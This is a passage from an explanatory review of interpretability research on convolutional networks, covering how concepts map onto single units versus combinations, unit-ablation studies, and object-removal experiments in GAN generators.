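For networks trained on labelled images, the combinations outlined concepts two to four times as well as the best single filter. For networks trained without labels, for example to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame, they did five to six times as well. The best single filters for "dog" and "train" scored zero on many images that contained a dog or a train, often because no activation reached the threshold.

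In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the learned weights did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts in outlining and 88.1% in classification. Training could have found that single filter, since it is one of the possible combinations, so the cases where the weights did worse point to a problem with the training. Fong and Vedaldi traced most of these cases to very small objects or too few examples. Of the 133 failures in classification, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images.

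Net2Vec measured how many filters a concept needs by keeping only those with the largest weights and training again, as Agrawal and colleagues had done. In segmentation, performance peaked at about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Even a concept that seems simple to a person, such as a colour, can need half of the layer's 256 filters. In classification, performance levelled off by about 50 filters for most kinds of concept, and at about 15 for scenes.

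For parts and materials, performance fell again when more than 8 filters were available. Extra filters cannot remove information, because the classifier could give them a weight of zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the fall to unstable training on concepts that are hard to outline. The best number of filters therefore depends partly on the training procedure, and for parts it might be higher than 8 with more examples or a better procedure.

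*Net2Vec* also counted how often the same filter was the best one for several concepts. About 15% of the filters in the first layer were the best for at least 20 concepts in outlining and at least 30 in classification. Some sharing was inevitable here too, since that layer has 64 filters and every concept must have a best one, however poor. The concepts that share a filter can also be related. Filter 66 in the last convolutional layer was the best one for sheep, horses and cows, which Broden labels separately, and it seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals.

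Single units still matter. In the last convolutional layer, for 82% of the concepts, the filters that outlined the concept better on their own also tended to receive larger weights. A filter named "dog" usually carries some of the information about dogs, and combining it with other filters adds information it lacks.

### Units against random directions

The weights that *Net2Vec* learns for a concept define a direction in the layer. If concepts correspond to directions, single units might be no more meaningful than any other direction, and researchers might have found meaning in them only because they looked there. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reached this conclusion in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

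Their experiment used the same procedure for units and for directions. Write φ(x) for the list of activations that an image x produces in a layer. To examine a unit, they searched a set of images held out from training for those with the highest activation. To examine a direction, they drew a list of random weights v and searched for the images with the highest weighted sum:

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), v⟩

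"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions in a layer's activation space, both in networks trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet. In a digit network, one unit seemed to favour a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction seemed to favour a loop at the lower left. The images for units and for random directions looked about equally coherent, so the paper concluded that meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units".

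The evidence was a few rows of images that the researchers judged by eye. They acknowledged that their analysis did not explain how a direction behaves on other images. There is also reason to expect coherent groups from almost any direction. If a layer places similar images close together, the images furthest along a given direction will tend to resemble each other, even if the direction as a whole has no meaning.

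Bau and colleagues tested the same idea with Network Dissection. If training aligns concepts with individual units, replacing the units with random directions should reduce the number of concepts detected. Otherwise, the replacement should change which concepts appear but not how many. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places and applied a random rotation to its 256 activations at each position. A rotation preserves the lengths of activation vectors and the angles between them, so only the axes change. Each activation in the rotated layer is a weighted sum of all 256 original ones. They then scored the rotated layer as if its axes were units.

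The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original. When the layer was rotated gradually, the number fell as the rotation increased. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places and on ImageNet. The number fell in both networks, but more in the Places network, which started with more detectors.

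The two results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images that produced the strongest activations, while Network Dissection compares all of a unit's strongest regions with labels across the whole collection. These measures can disagree. Zhou and colleagues found that a rotated direction matching heads had very consistent top images, but overlapped less with the labelled heads across the full dataset than the best single unit did. *Feature Visualization* supports a middle position, reporting that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do.

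Random directions are a weak baseline, however, because there is no particular reason to expect a rotation chosen without regard to the concepts to produce a good dog detector. The rotation experiment shows that units match labelled concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do, which makes units a sensible place to start searching for concepts. But *Net2Vec* shows that a mixture fitted to a concept usually matches it better than a single unit does.

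### Why the rotated layer still works

Rotating the activations removed most of the matches between units and concepts but lost no information. The network can be written as g(f(x)), where f is everything up to the layer in question and g is everything after it. If the rotated activations are r = Qf(x), the reverse rotation Qᵀ recovers f(x) exactly, so g(Qᵀr) equals the original output g(f(x)) for every image.

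The ski resort example shows the arithmetic. The score was 1 + 0.5 × snow + 0.25 × tree, which gave 5 for a photograph with snow at 6 and tree at 4. Rotate the two axes as follows:

r₁ = 0.8 × snow + 0.6 × tree
r₂ = −0.6 × snow + 0.8 × tree

For this photograph, r₁ is 7.2 and r₂ is −0.4. Neither number represents snow or trees, but the next layer can compute the same score of 5 from them with only a change of weights: 1 + 0.55 × r₁ − 0.1 × r₂.

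Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a network can learn such weights. They froze the convolutional part of an AlexNet that had 50.3% accuracy on Places, rotated its output, and trained new fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the layers without the rotation. Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalization reduces the number of detectors by making it easier for training to rotate the axes, but did not test this.

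### How a nonlinearity favours the unit axes

Training probably aligns some concepts with units because of ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. The experiment rotated the activations only after this step, which probably explains why rotation didn't hurt performance even though training had aligned some concepts with units.

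Suppose one photograph has snow at 5 and tree at 0, and another has snow at 3.2 and tree at 2.4. ReLU leaves both unchanged, since none of the values are negative. If the same rotation comes before ReLU, the first photograph becomes r₁ = 4 and r₂ = −3, and the second becomes r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 0. ReLU then changes the −3 to 0, so every later layer receives the same values for both photographs.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested this in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They rotated the first layer's values before ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the rest, then did the same to each later layer in turn. Retraining could not make up for the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when they gave the frozen layers random weights.

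In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes "privileged" if something in the architecture, such as ReLU, makes them different from other directions. Without such a step, one could apply any invertible linear transformation to a layer and undo it in the next layer's weights, changing the axes without changing the network's output. ReLU encourages features to line up with units, but Elhage and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee this.

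Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if a linear mapping (plus a constant) converts one ReLU network's values into another's, both before and after the ReLU, then each unit that the task uses in one network must correspond to a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. A ReLU unit's output is zero when its input is negative and rises with the input when it is positive, so it has a kink at zero. Later weights can stretch and mix these outputs but cannot move the kinks, so the kinks must occur in the same places in both networks. The theorem does not imply that a person could name those units.

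Real networks match each other only partly. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, paired similar units in separately trained convolutional networks and found that rotating one network's axes made the pairs less similar. This held even across different architectures and training sets. Yet Brown and colleagues found no single set of axes on which training converges. Widening their networks barely improved the match between units, and except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Although the first study's comparison is with rotated axes and the second's is with untrained networks, both results fit the view that arbitrary axes work badly but many different sets of axes work well.

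### Information the network may not use

A classifier trained on a layer can find information that the rest of the network does not use, such as the output of a unit that responds to trees but has zero weight in later layers. Yamins and Nayebi account for this in their theorem by not counting a unit as used if all its outgoing weights are zero, however informative its activation may be.

AlexNet's last convolutional layer passes on 9,216 activations after pooling, 36 from each of its 256 filters. Each of the 4,096 units in the next layer, fc6, takes one weighted sum of these activations. The activations could therefore change along at least 5,120 independent directions without altering any of those sums. The network cannot use differences along these directions, but a separate classifier with access to all 9,216 activations can.

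The opposite error is also possible, because Fong and Vedaldi note that their method is limited to linear combinations and so can miss a concept that later layers extract in a more complicated way. The number of units a classifier needs therefore doesn't measure how many the network uses. For instance, ImageNet has no general class for people, yet a single filter in an AlexNet trained on it reached half of full performance at recognising them. The network might use this filter to recognise things that people wear or carry, or it might hardly use it at all, and Agrawal and colleagues' counts are compatible with both.

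## Removing one unit at a time

To find out which units a network uses, researchers can remove one and see what the network gets wrong. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues did this and found that units highly selective for one class mattered no more than other units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing a single selective unit could badly damage the recognition of particular classes. Both findings can be true, though they seemed to contradict each other, because the first group measured performance over all classes together and the second also looked at each class separately.

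### Memorizing and generalizing

Morcos and colleagues instead asked why some networks generalize, meaning they classify new images correctly, while others only memorize their training images. Researchers already knew that a large network can learn randomly assigned labels, which it can only do by memorizing. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so removing random units from a memorizing network should be more likely to remove something it needs.

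They tested this on three networks: a fully connected one with two hidden layers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one (ResNet-50) for ImageNet. They trained some copies on the true labels and others on data with a fraction of the labels shuffled. They then set units to zero one after another, in random order, and recorded the accuracy as they went. They removed units from every layer of the digit network, but only from the last three layers of the other two.

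The result is a cumulative ablation curve, which starts near 100% accuracy and falls to chance once no units are left. The curve shows accuracy on the training images, because a network that has learned shuffled labels can't do well on new ones. The curves fell sooner for networks trained on shuffled labels, though not always in exact order of how many labels had been shuffled. Adding random noise to all the units at once, which disturbs random directions instead of single units, also did more harm to the networks that had memorized shuffled labels.

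Shuffled labels force a network to memorize, so the researchers also trained 200 networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels. These networks shared an architecture and differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The five that generalized best kept more of their accuracy when units were removed than the five that generalized worst. To compare all 200, the researchers used the area under each curve, which is larger the longer a network keeps its accuracy. Networks with a larger area generally made fewer additional errors on new images. Much of this relationship came from differences between separate clusters of networks, but it also appeared within clusters.

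In another 192 CIFAR-10 networks, trained with 96 combinations of settings, the area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures order the networks identically, −1 if they order them in reverse, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.) The researchers repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. That combination was among the five best 83% of the time.

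Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern for individual images in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. For a given image, they then removed the most important units one by one until the network changed its answer. Mislabelled images, which the network must have memorized, took far fewer removals than correctly labelled ones, often only around five. These units were scattered over several layers.

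Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues suspected that a network could adapt to this by keeping just enough spare copies of what it had memorized, without becoming less dependent on individual units in general. They trained networks to classify digits with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%, and each lost little accuracy until the share of units removed reached the fraction used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct labels, as the spare-copies explanation predicts.

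Batch normalization, the rescaling technique that reduced the number of detectors in Network Dissection, made CIFAR-10 networks much more robust to removing units. It also lowered the units' class selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class, which suggests that each unit carried some information about several classes. The more robust networks had less selective units, so it was reasonable to ask whether selective units were useful at all.

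### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues removed each unit individually and compared the rise in test loss with the unit's class selectivity index. Loss is a measure of error that also takes the network's confidence into account. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, too, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

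Pooling all the layers can by itself produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance, because selectivity rises with depth in these networks and removing early units does more damage than removing late ones. The least selective units would therefore tend to look the most important even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer separately, and found that most of the negative relationship came from the early layers. In the later layers, where units are most likely to respond to whole objects, selectivity and importance were unrelated.

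*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018), a summary for general readers, said that "cat neurons", which are active only for images of cats, are no more important than neurons that respond to a confusing mixture of images. The original paper warned that methods based on highly selective units, or on finding the best image for a unit, may mislead. It also noted, as the summary did not, that the researchers had measured selectivity only for classes and did not know whether the result would extend to features such as curves or fur.

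A bigger problem with the cat neuron example is that the experiment measured the loss over all classes and did not report cats separately. It therefore doesn't show whether the neuron helps the network recognise cats, as one would expect it to.

### The bed unit

Zhou and colleagues did report results for each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and on a version of Places with 365 kinds of scene. They then removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, and measured accuracy on images held out from training.

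The main example is unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. The photographs that activate it most strongly show beds. Removing the unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and the classes with the next largest drops included fountains and hot springs. These examples support the causal claim well because accuracy fell on the classes one would expect from each unit's label.

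Such examples were common. For more than half of the 256 units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Zhou and colleagues also removed several units for the same class, choosing at each step the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on that class. On average across classes, removing five units this way lowered the chosen class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Average accuracy started at only about 50%, so little remained after ten removals. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

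The size of these effects depends on how the network was trained. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet reduced the damage that removing one unit could do to a single class, consistent with what Morcos and colleagues had found. Dropping out half of the last convolutional layer's units during training reduced this damage much more and left far fewer units that matched a labelled concept. Removing units in the layer below then did more damage, possibly because some of the specialization had moved there.

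### Why both results can hold

If every class has the same number of test images, the overall loss of accuracy D is the average of the losses d_c in the C separate classes:

D = (1/C) Σ d_c

Suppose a network has 365 classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 20 points and affects no other class, overall accuracy falls by 20/365, or about 0.05 points. If removing another unit lowers accuracy on every class by 0.1 points, overall accuracy falls by 0.1. The second unit looks about twice as important, though its effect on any one class is too small to notice. Selective units are more likely to be of the first kind, so they tend to rank low when units are ranked by overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding in their own AlexNet, where removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but they disagreed about what it implied.

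Leavitt and Morcos give a slightly different explanation, that gains in other classes often compensate for the loss. Zhou and colleagues did see gains, but only slight ones, and the small overall loss from removing the bed unit can be explained without them. An overall loss of 0.2 points, averaged over 365 classes, is a total of 73 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these, which leaves a net loss of about 35 points across the other 363 classes.

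In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues looked for both effects in AlexNet and in VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16. They removed the units of the first two fully connected layers one at a time. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it had a rank correlation of −0.43, almost the same as in the CIFAR-10 network. They then examined 597 units in that layer that were more selective than the median and whose removal had improved overall performance. Removing one of these units typically made the network slightly worse on the unit's preferred class and slightly better on the others.

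The researchers had selected units whose removal improved overall performance, so if the preferred class got worse, the other classes had to improve on average. Their gain is therefore not a separate finding. The selection did not guarantee the loss in the preferred class, and that loss supports Zhou and colleagues. A unit can help with its own class even when the network as a whole does slightly better without it. "Unselective" is also a relative term in this study, since the median selectivity in the layer was 0.90 and the example of an unselective unit scored 0.71.

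Averaging accuracy over classes hides less damage when there are fewer classes. A 23-point drop like the bed unit's, in one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is hard to miss. Yet the strongest negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues reported came from CIFAR-10. Averaging could still explain it, because to lower overall accuracy equally, a selective unit must do ten times as much damage to its own class as a broadly useful unit does to each of the ten. But Zhou and colleagues tested no network with so few classes, so their results don't show that this explanation applies.

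The effect of removing selective units also depends on the layer. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and removed units in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective. This reduced overall accuracy less than removing units in random order in the early and middle parts of the networks, but more in the last part. One possible reason is that removing many selective units in the last part damages many classes at once, enough to noticeably lower overall accuracy.

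### Bad luck in the worst of 365 classes

When a study reports only the largest of 365 single-class accuracy losses, that loss partly reflects chance. Removing any unit will change some of the network's answers, and in some class those changes will happen to be mostly for the worse.

A rough calculation shows how large a loss chance alone could produce in the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images for each class in Places. Suppose that removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 20 of them, and that each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The net change in a class is then the sum of 20 random steps of +1 or −1, which has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 images (2.2 percentage points). Among 365 such classes, the largest loss will on average be about three standard deviations, or 6 to 7 points, even though the unit has no systematic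 effect on any of them.

A worst-class loss of 5 points would therefore be no evidence that a unit matters to that class. Under the same assumptions, chance would produce a loss above 10 points for fewer than one unit in 500, but Zhou and colleagues found such losses for more than half the units in the layer. Chance could produce that many only if removing a typical unit changed nearly a quarter of the classifications at random. The bed unit's 23-point loss for youth hostels is about ten standard deviations. Chance probably exaggerates many of the reported maximum losses by a few points, but it can't explain the overall pattern.

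The same objection is much stronger on ImageNet, where the researchers had only 50 test images per class and 1,000 classes to choose from. If a tenth of the images switch at random between correctly and incorrectly classified, the change in a class's accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and the worst class will lose about 15 points by chance. A loss of 10 points in one class would therefore be very weak evidence that the removed unit matters to that class.

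Zhou and colleagues ran a control experiment that helps with this problem, although they designed it to test whether units are special. They randomly rotated the layer's activations, set one rotated activation to zero, and reversed the rotation. This removes a random direction instead of a unit. In the earlier example, a photograph with snow at 6 and tree at 4 had rotated activations of 7.2 and −0.4. Setting the 7.2 to zero and rotating back gives 0.24 for snow and −0.32 for tree, so one removal changes both units.

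The comparison is reasonably fair because a rotation preserves the sum of the squared activations. For example, 6² + 4² and 7.2² + 0.4² both equal 52. On average, removing a random direction therefore removes as much activity as removing a unit. For both units and random directions, the worst-class loss is the largest across 365 classes, so selection inflates both in the same way. Single units still produced larger worst-class losses than random directions in both AlexNet and ResNet18, so picking the worst class does not fully explain the damage to particular classes. However, removing a direction fitted to bedrooms might damage bedroom classification more than removing any single unit.

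The figures for removing five and ten units are less reliable. Zhou and colleagues defined accuracy throughout as accuracy on the held-out images, so they seem to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same images. If removing a unit changes a tenth of the predictions at random, removing the most damaging of 256 units will lower a class's accuracy by about 6 percentage points by chance alone, and later choices will add to this. A comparison with randomly chosen units doesn't correct for this, because nobody selected those units for the damage they do. Bau and colleagues avoided the problem in 2020 by ranking units on the training images and measuring the damage on held-out ones.

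Another solution is to repeat the experiment on many networks. Hooker, Courville and colleagues did this for pruning, which removes individual weights rather than whole units, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each level of pruning and 30 without pruning, then compared the change in each class's average accuracy with the change in overall accuracy. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but in 170 of the 1,000 classes the change differed significantly from the overall change.

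At the threshold Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 classes would count as affected by chance. The 68 classes they found after removing 30% of the weights are not far above that number, but 170 classes are far above it. The average loss among the affected classes was also much larger than the average gain. These results show that a stable overall accuracy can conceal real damage to some classes, though they do not show that single units are important to single classes.

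### Which class suffers

Leavitt and Morcos point out that, in the results of Zhou and colleagues, removing a unit did not always reduce accuracy most for the unit's preferred class. One would expect it to if a unit's selectivity indicated its role. A possible reason is that one unit can help with several classes. Places has no class called "bed", and the bed unit can help the network recognise any scene in which a bed is informative. How much accuracy falls for each scene also depends on what else the network can use to recognise it.

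Zhou and colleagues tested how well one can predict which class is damaged most by removing a unit. They trained five AlexNets on Places from different starting weights and fitted a simple classifier to the units in the last convolutional layer of three of them. The classifier predicted the most damaged class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, and it was right for 38% of the units in the other two networks. Using the unit's overlap with labelled concepts instead gave 39%. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, so both measures are informative about what a unit does, but they give the wrong class for most units. Some of the errors are probably unavoidable, because when no class loses much more than 7 points, chance may determine which one loses most.

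The two groups also disagreed about how strong the relationship was. Zhou and colleagues described the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its largest class loss as particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put it at about −0.22 and called it significant but relatively weak. The minus sign means that removing more selective units causes larger losses, and a correlation of this size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. Barrett and colleagues accepted that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but stressed that many others were unimportant.

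The later description is more accurate. A high selectivity index makes it somewhat more likely that some class depends on a unit, but an experimenter still has to remove the unit to find out. Results from recent studies of other kinds of network are similarly mixed. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), removing 22 neurons that an audio network used for both angry and happy speech lowered its accuracy on those two emotions and changed its accuracy on the others little, while random removals had smaller, scattered effects. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026), by contrast, restoring the neurons most selective for speckle, a grainy image noise, did not improve image reconstruction.

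The size of a unit's weights may also indicate how important the unit is. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the weights' absolute values was related to both the overall loss and the largest class loss. Morcos and colleagues had found that this sum was unrelated to selectivity in their ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network, so a highly selective unit need not have large weights. Size is a less reliable guide to the importance of individual weights than of whole units. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, found that the largest tenth of a network's weights overlapped by at most about 25% with the tenth that mattered most to accuracy, compared with 10% expected by chance.

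It remains unclear why so many selective units seem not to matter. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, suggested that other units in the same layer can substitute for them, but the pattern they found in small networks disappeared in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

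## Removing or activating small chosen sets of units

If several units support the same class, removing one may reveal little about their combined effect. Zhou and colleagues removed up to ten units at once from AlexNet, and Bau and colleagues (2020) removed as many as 492 of a layer's 512 units. Other researchers activated sets of units. These experiments are the best evidence that a few units can control a class or an object, though the strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers chose the units.

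### Twenty units for each scene

The network was a VGG-16 trained on Places to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each class, Bau and colleagues removed the 512 units of conv5_3 one at a time and measured how well the network could still tell that class from all the others. Their measure was balanced accuracy, which for ski resorts is

(share of ski resorts recognised + share of other scenes rejected) / 2

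Guessing gives 50%, and so does never answering "ski resort". The four units whose removal did the most damage responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed whole sets of units at once:

| Units removed from conv5_3 | Ski resorts against all other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
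| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| *Chance* | 50% | 0.27% |

Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's own top 20 units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points. The researchers measured these effects on photographs they had not used to rank the units, so luck in choosing the units cannot explain them.

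For ski resorts, the 20 units alone preserved 88% of the network's advantage over chance (27.7 of 31.4 points). Agrawal and colleagues, who used a separate classifier on the outputs of AlexNet's filters, had needed a median of 40 filters to reach 90% of full performance. The networks and measures differ, but in both studies tens of units were enough for most of the full performance.

### What the twenty units are enough for

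The 20 units are enough to tell ski resorts from everything else, but far from enough to classify scenes in general. Their accuracy over all classes is 2.1%, which is what a network would score if it recognised every photograph from about eight classes and none from the rest.

Even for ski resorts, very different networks could have a balanced accuracy of 77.7%. The held-out set has 100 photographs per class, so it contains 100 ski resorts and 36,400 other scenes. A network would score 77.7% if it correctly labelled 56 of the ski resorts and mislabelled about 220 other photographs as ski resorts. Four in five of its "ski resort" labels would then be wrong. A network that correctly labelled 78 ski resorts and mislabelled about 8,200 other photographs as ski resorts would get the same score, but 99% of its "ski resort" labels would be wrong.

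The drop to 53.5% shows that this network, with its present weights, depends on the 20 units to recognize ski resorts, which is what matters for explaining how it works. Other units may also carry information about ski resorts. Setting units that support "ski resort" to zero lowers that class's score, so another class may score higher even if the remaining 492 units still respond differently to ski resorts. Retraining the later layers might then restore much of the lost accuracy. Bau and colleagues point out that researchers who shrink networks by removing many units can recover overall accuracy this way.

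### Sets that overlap

Bau and colleagues picked a new set of 20 units for each of the 365 classes. The layer has only 512 units, so the sets must overlap. Together they contain 365 × 20 = 7,300 places, which means an average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes.

Overall accuracy could change little even if no unit specialized in ski resorts. Two sets of 20 drawn at random from 512 units would share only 0.8 units on average, so removing the ski resort set would usually take away no more than one of another class's 20 most important units. The loss of 0.7 points in overall accuracy is also larger than it looks, because it adds up to about 256 points over 365 classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these, so the other classes must have lost more than 100 points between them.

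Shared units fit the view that the network divides scenes into objects, since snow helps to identify several kinds of place. Bau and colleagues counted how many classes had each unit among their four most important. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average is 365 × 4 / 512, or about 2.9. Units that were important to many classes matched labelled concepts best, and those important to one class or none matched them less well, which further supports this view. The units that are easiest to name are therefore unlike grandmother cells for scenes, because many scenes depend on them.

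Part of this relationship may come from the choice of labels. The labeled concepts were mostly common objects and their parts, which appear in many kinds of scene. A pattern found only in bowling alleys might have no label, so a unit that responded to it would score poorly even if it responded consistently.

### Choosing units by their effect

Selecting units by how much their removal lowers a class's score can make the class appear to depend on fewer units than it does. Suppose all 512 units contribute to the score for ski resorts, and their contributions follow a bell curve with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The contributions add up to about 51. The 20 largest add up to about 45, and the other 492 to only about 6. Removing the 20 would bring the score close to zero, and keeping only those 20 would nearly preserve it. The other 492 units still affect the score, but almost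 half of them lower it and the rest raise it, so their effects mostly cancel.

Real networks are more complicated than this simple sum, but some of their units also seem to work against a class. Bau and colleagues found that removing the units least important to a class could even improve accuracy on it. A small set of units can therefore be both necessary and sufficient even if the code involves most of the layer. Good performance with a few units doesn't rule out a distributed code either. Castillo, Dhar and O'Toole (2020) found that even a small random sample of units can be enough to read such a code in a network trained to identify faces.

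The chosen units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which the selection did not guarantee. This is better evidence for the causal claim than the size of the drop in accuracy, because the units were selected in a way that ensured they would affect accuracy.

Bau and colleagues also checked their removal results without removing any units. They used an adversarial attack, a program that makes tiny changes to a photograph's pixels until the network misclassifies it. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, with no visible change to the photograph. It reduced the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and increased those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that the removal experiments had ranked as most important to the original class and the false one. The attack didn't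 use this ranking, so the result supports it independently. However, the result doesn't show that changes in the remaining units were unimportant.

### Removing objects from generated images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator often classifies the generated images as real. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generators that were each trained on one kind of place, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms.

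In a generator, the units come before the image. A unit whose map matches the trees in the finished picture can't be detecting them, but it may help to produce them. To test this, the researchers forced sets of units on or off and used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with an object, to measure the change. They defined the average causal effect of a set of units on an object c as

ACE = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

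Here s_c is the amount of the object that the segmentation network finds, x_on is the image with the units forced to a high value, and x_off is the image with the units at zero. E is the average over many images and positions.

To find a set with a large effect without testing every combination, the researchers gave each unit an adjustable weight α between 0 and 1. If a unit's normal activation is r and its average activation where the object appears is k, then

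off: (1 − α) · r
on: α · k + (1 − α) · r

With r = 2, k = 6 and α = 0.5, for example, the unit is set to 1 in the "off" image and 4 in the "on" image. The researchers used a program to adjust all the weights together to maximize the causal effect, with a penalty on large weights, and then took the 20 units with the highest weights.

This method chooses units by their effect, as the ski resort experiment did. In the generator experiments of their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used a simpler rule that makes a stricter test. They took the 20 units in a generator of church scenes whose maps overlapped most with trees, without first checking what removing them would do. Removing these units cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 images, as expected from their overlap with trees. Buildings stayed the same, and where a tree had hidden part of a building, the generator filled in walls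 and windows.

The segmentation network's regions have an average intersection over union of only 23.4% with human labels for objects. Still, its errors are unlikely to explain why more than half the tree pixels vanished while the buildings remained.

Nearly half the tree pixels survived, however, so other units must also be able to produce trees. The same was true of windows in a generator of kitchen images. Unit 314's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, but the generator often produced large windows when this unit was inactive.

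Some objects were much harder to remove than others. In conference rooms, switching off a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the set. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suggested in *GAN Dissection* that an object is hard to remove if the generator has learned that the scene always contains it. For example, a conference room needs chairs, and building codes require windows in bedrooms.

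Another possibility is that more units produce these objects, so removing 20 leaves too many in place. In other generators, the researchers counted 31 units matching tables or table parts in a layer of a dining room network, and 65 matching sofas in a layer of a living room network. A limit of 20 would cover less than a third of the sofa units. Removing a fixed fraction of the units that match each object would help distinguish the two explanations. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, concludes that not every object has a simple causal encoding.

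### Doors that appear only where they fit

Activating units tests whether they are sufficient to produce an object. Bau and colleagues took 20 door units from the church generator and raised their activations at one position in the layer's 8 by 8 grid. In suitable places, a door appeared in the finished image, with a size, colour and style that matched the building. An existing door sometimes just grew larger. The intervention worked best where there was a window, and it produced almost no doors in the sky or on a tree.

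Activating the door units is therefore enough to produce a door only in the right surroundings. To find out why doors failed to appear elsewhere, the researchers traced the change through the later layers. It grew to a peak eight layers after the intervention, and by the last convolutional layer it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. Something in the later layers evidently suppresses doors where they don't belong, but the researchers could not explain how. Any explanation of the generator in terms of its door units would have to include that mechanism.

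Bau (2021) calls the idea that one neuron represents one concept a "simplistic proposal" in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work. On the thesis's website, Bau compares the door experiment to Lettvin's story of the surgeon who removes the cells for "mother". The comparison is apt because in both cases the concept depends on a set of cells or units rather than a single one. But Lettvin's surgeon removed every trace of the concept, which the generator experiments rarely did.

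### Removing units that spoil images

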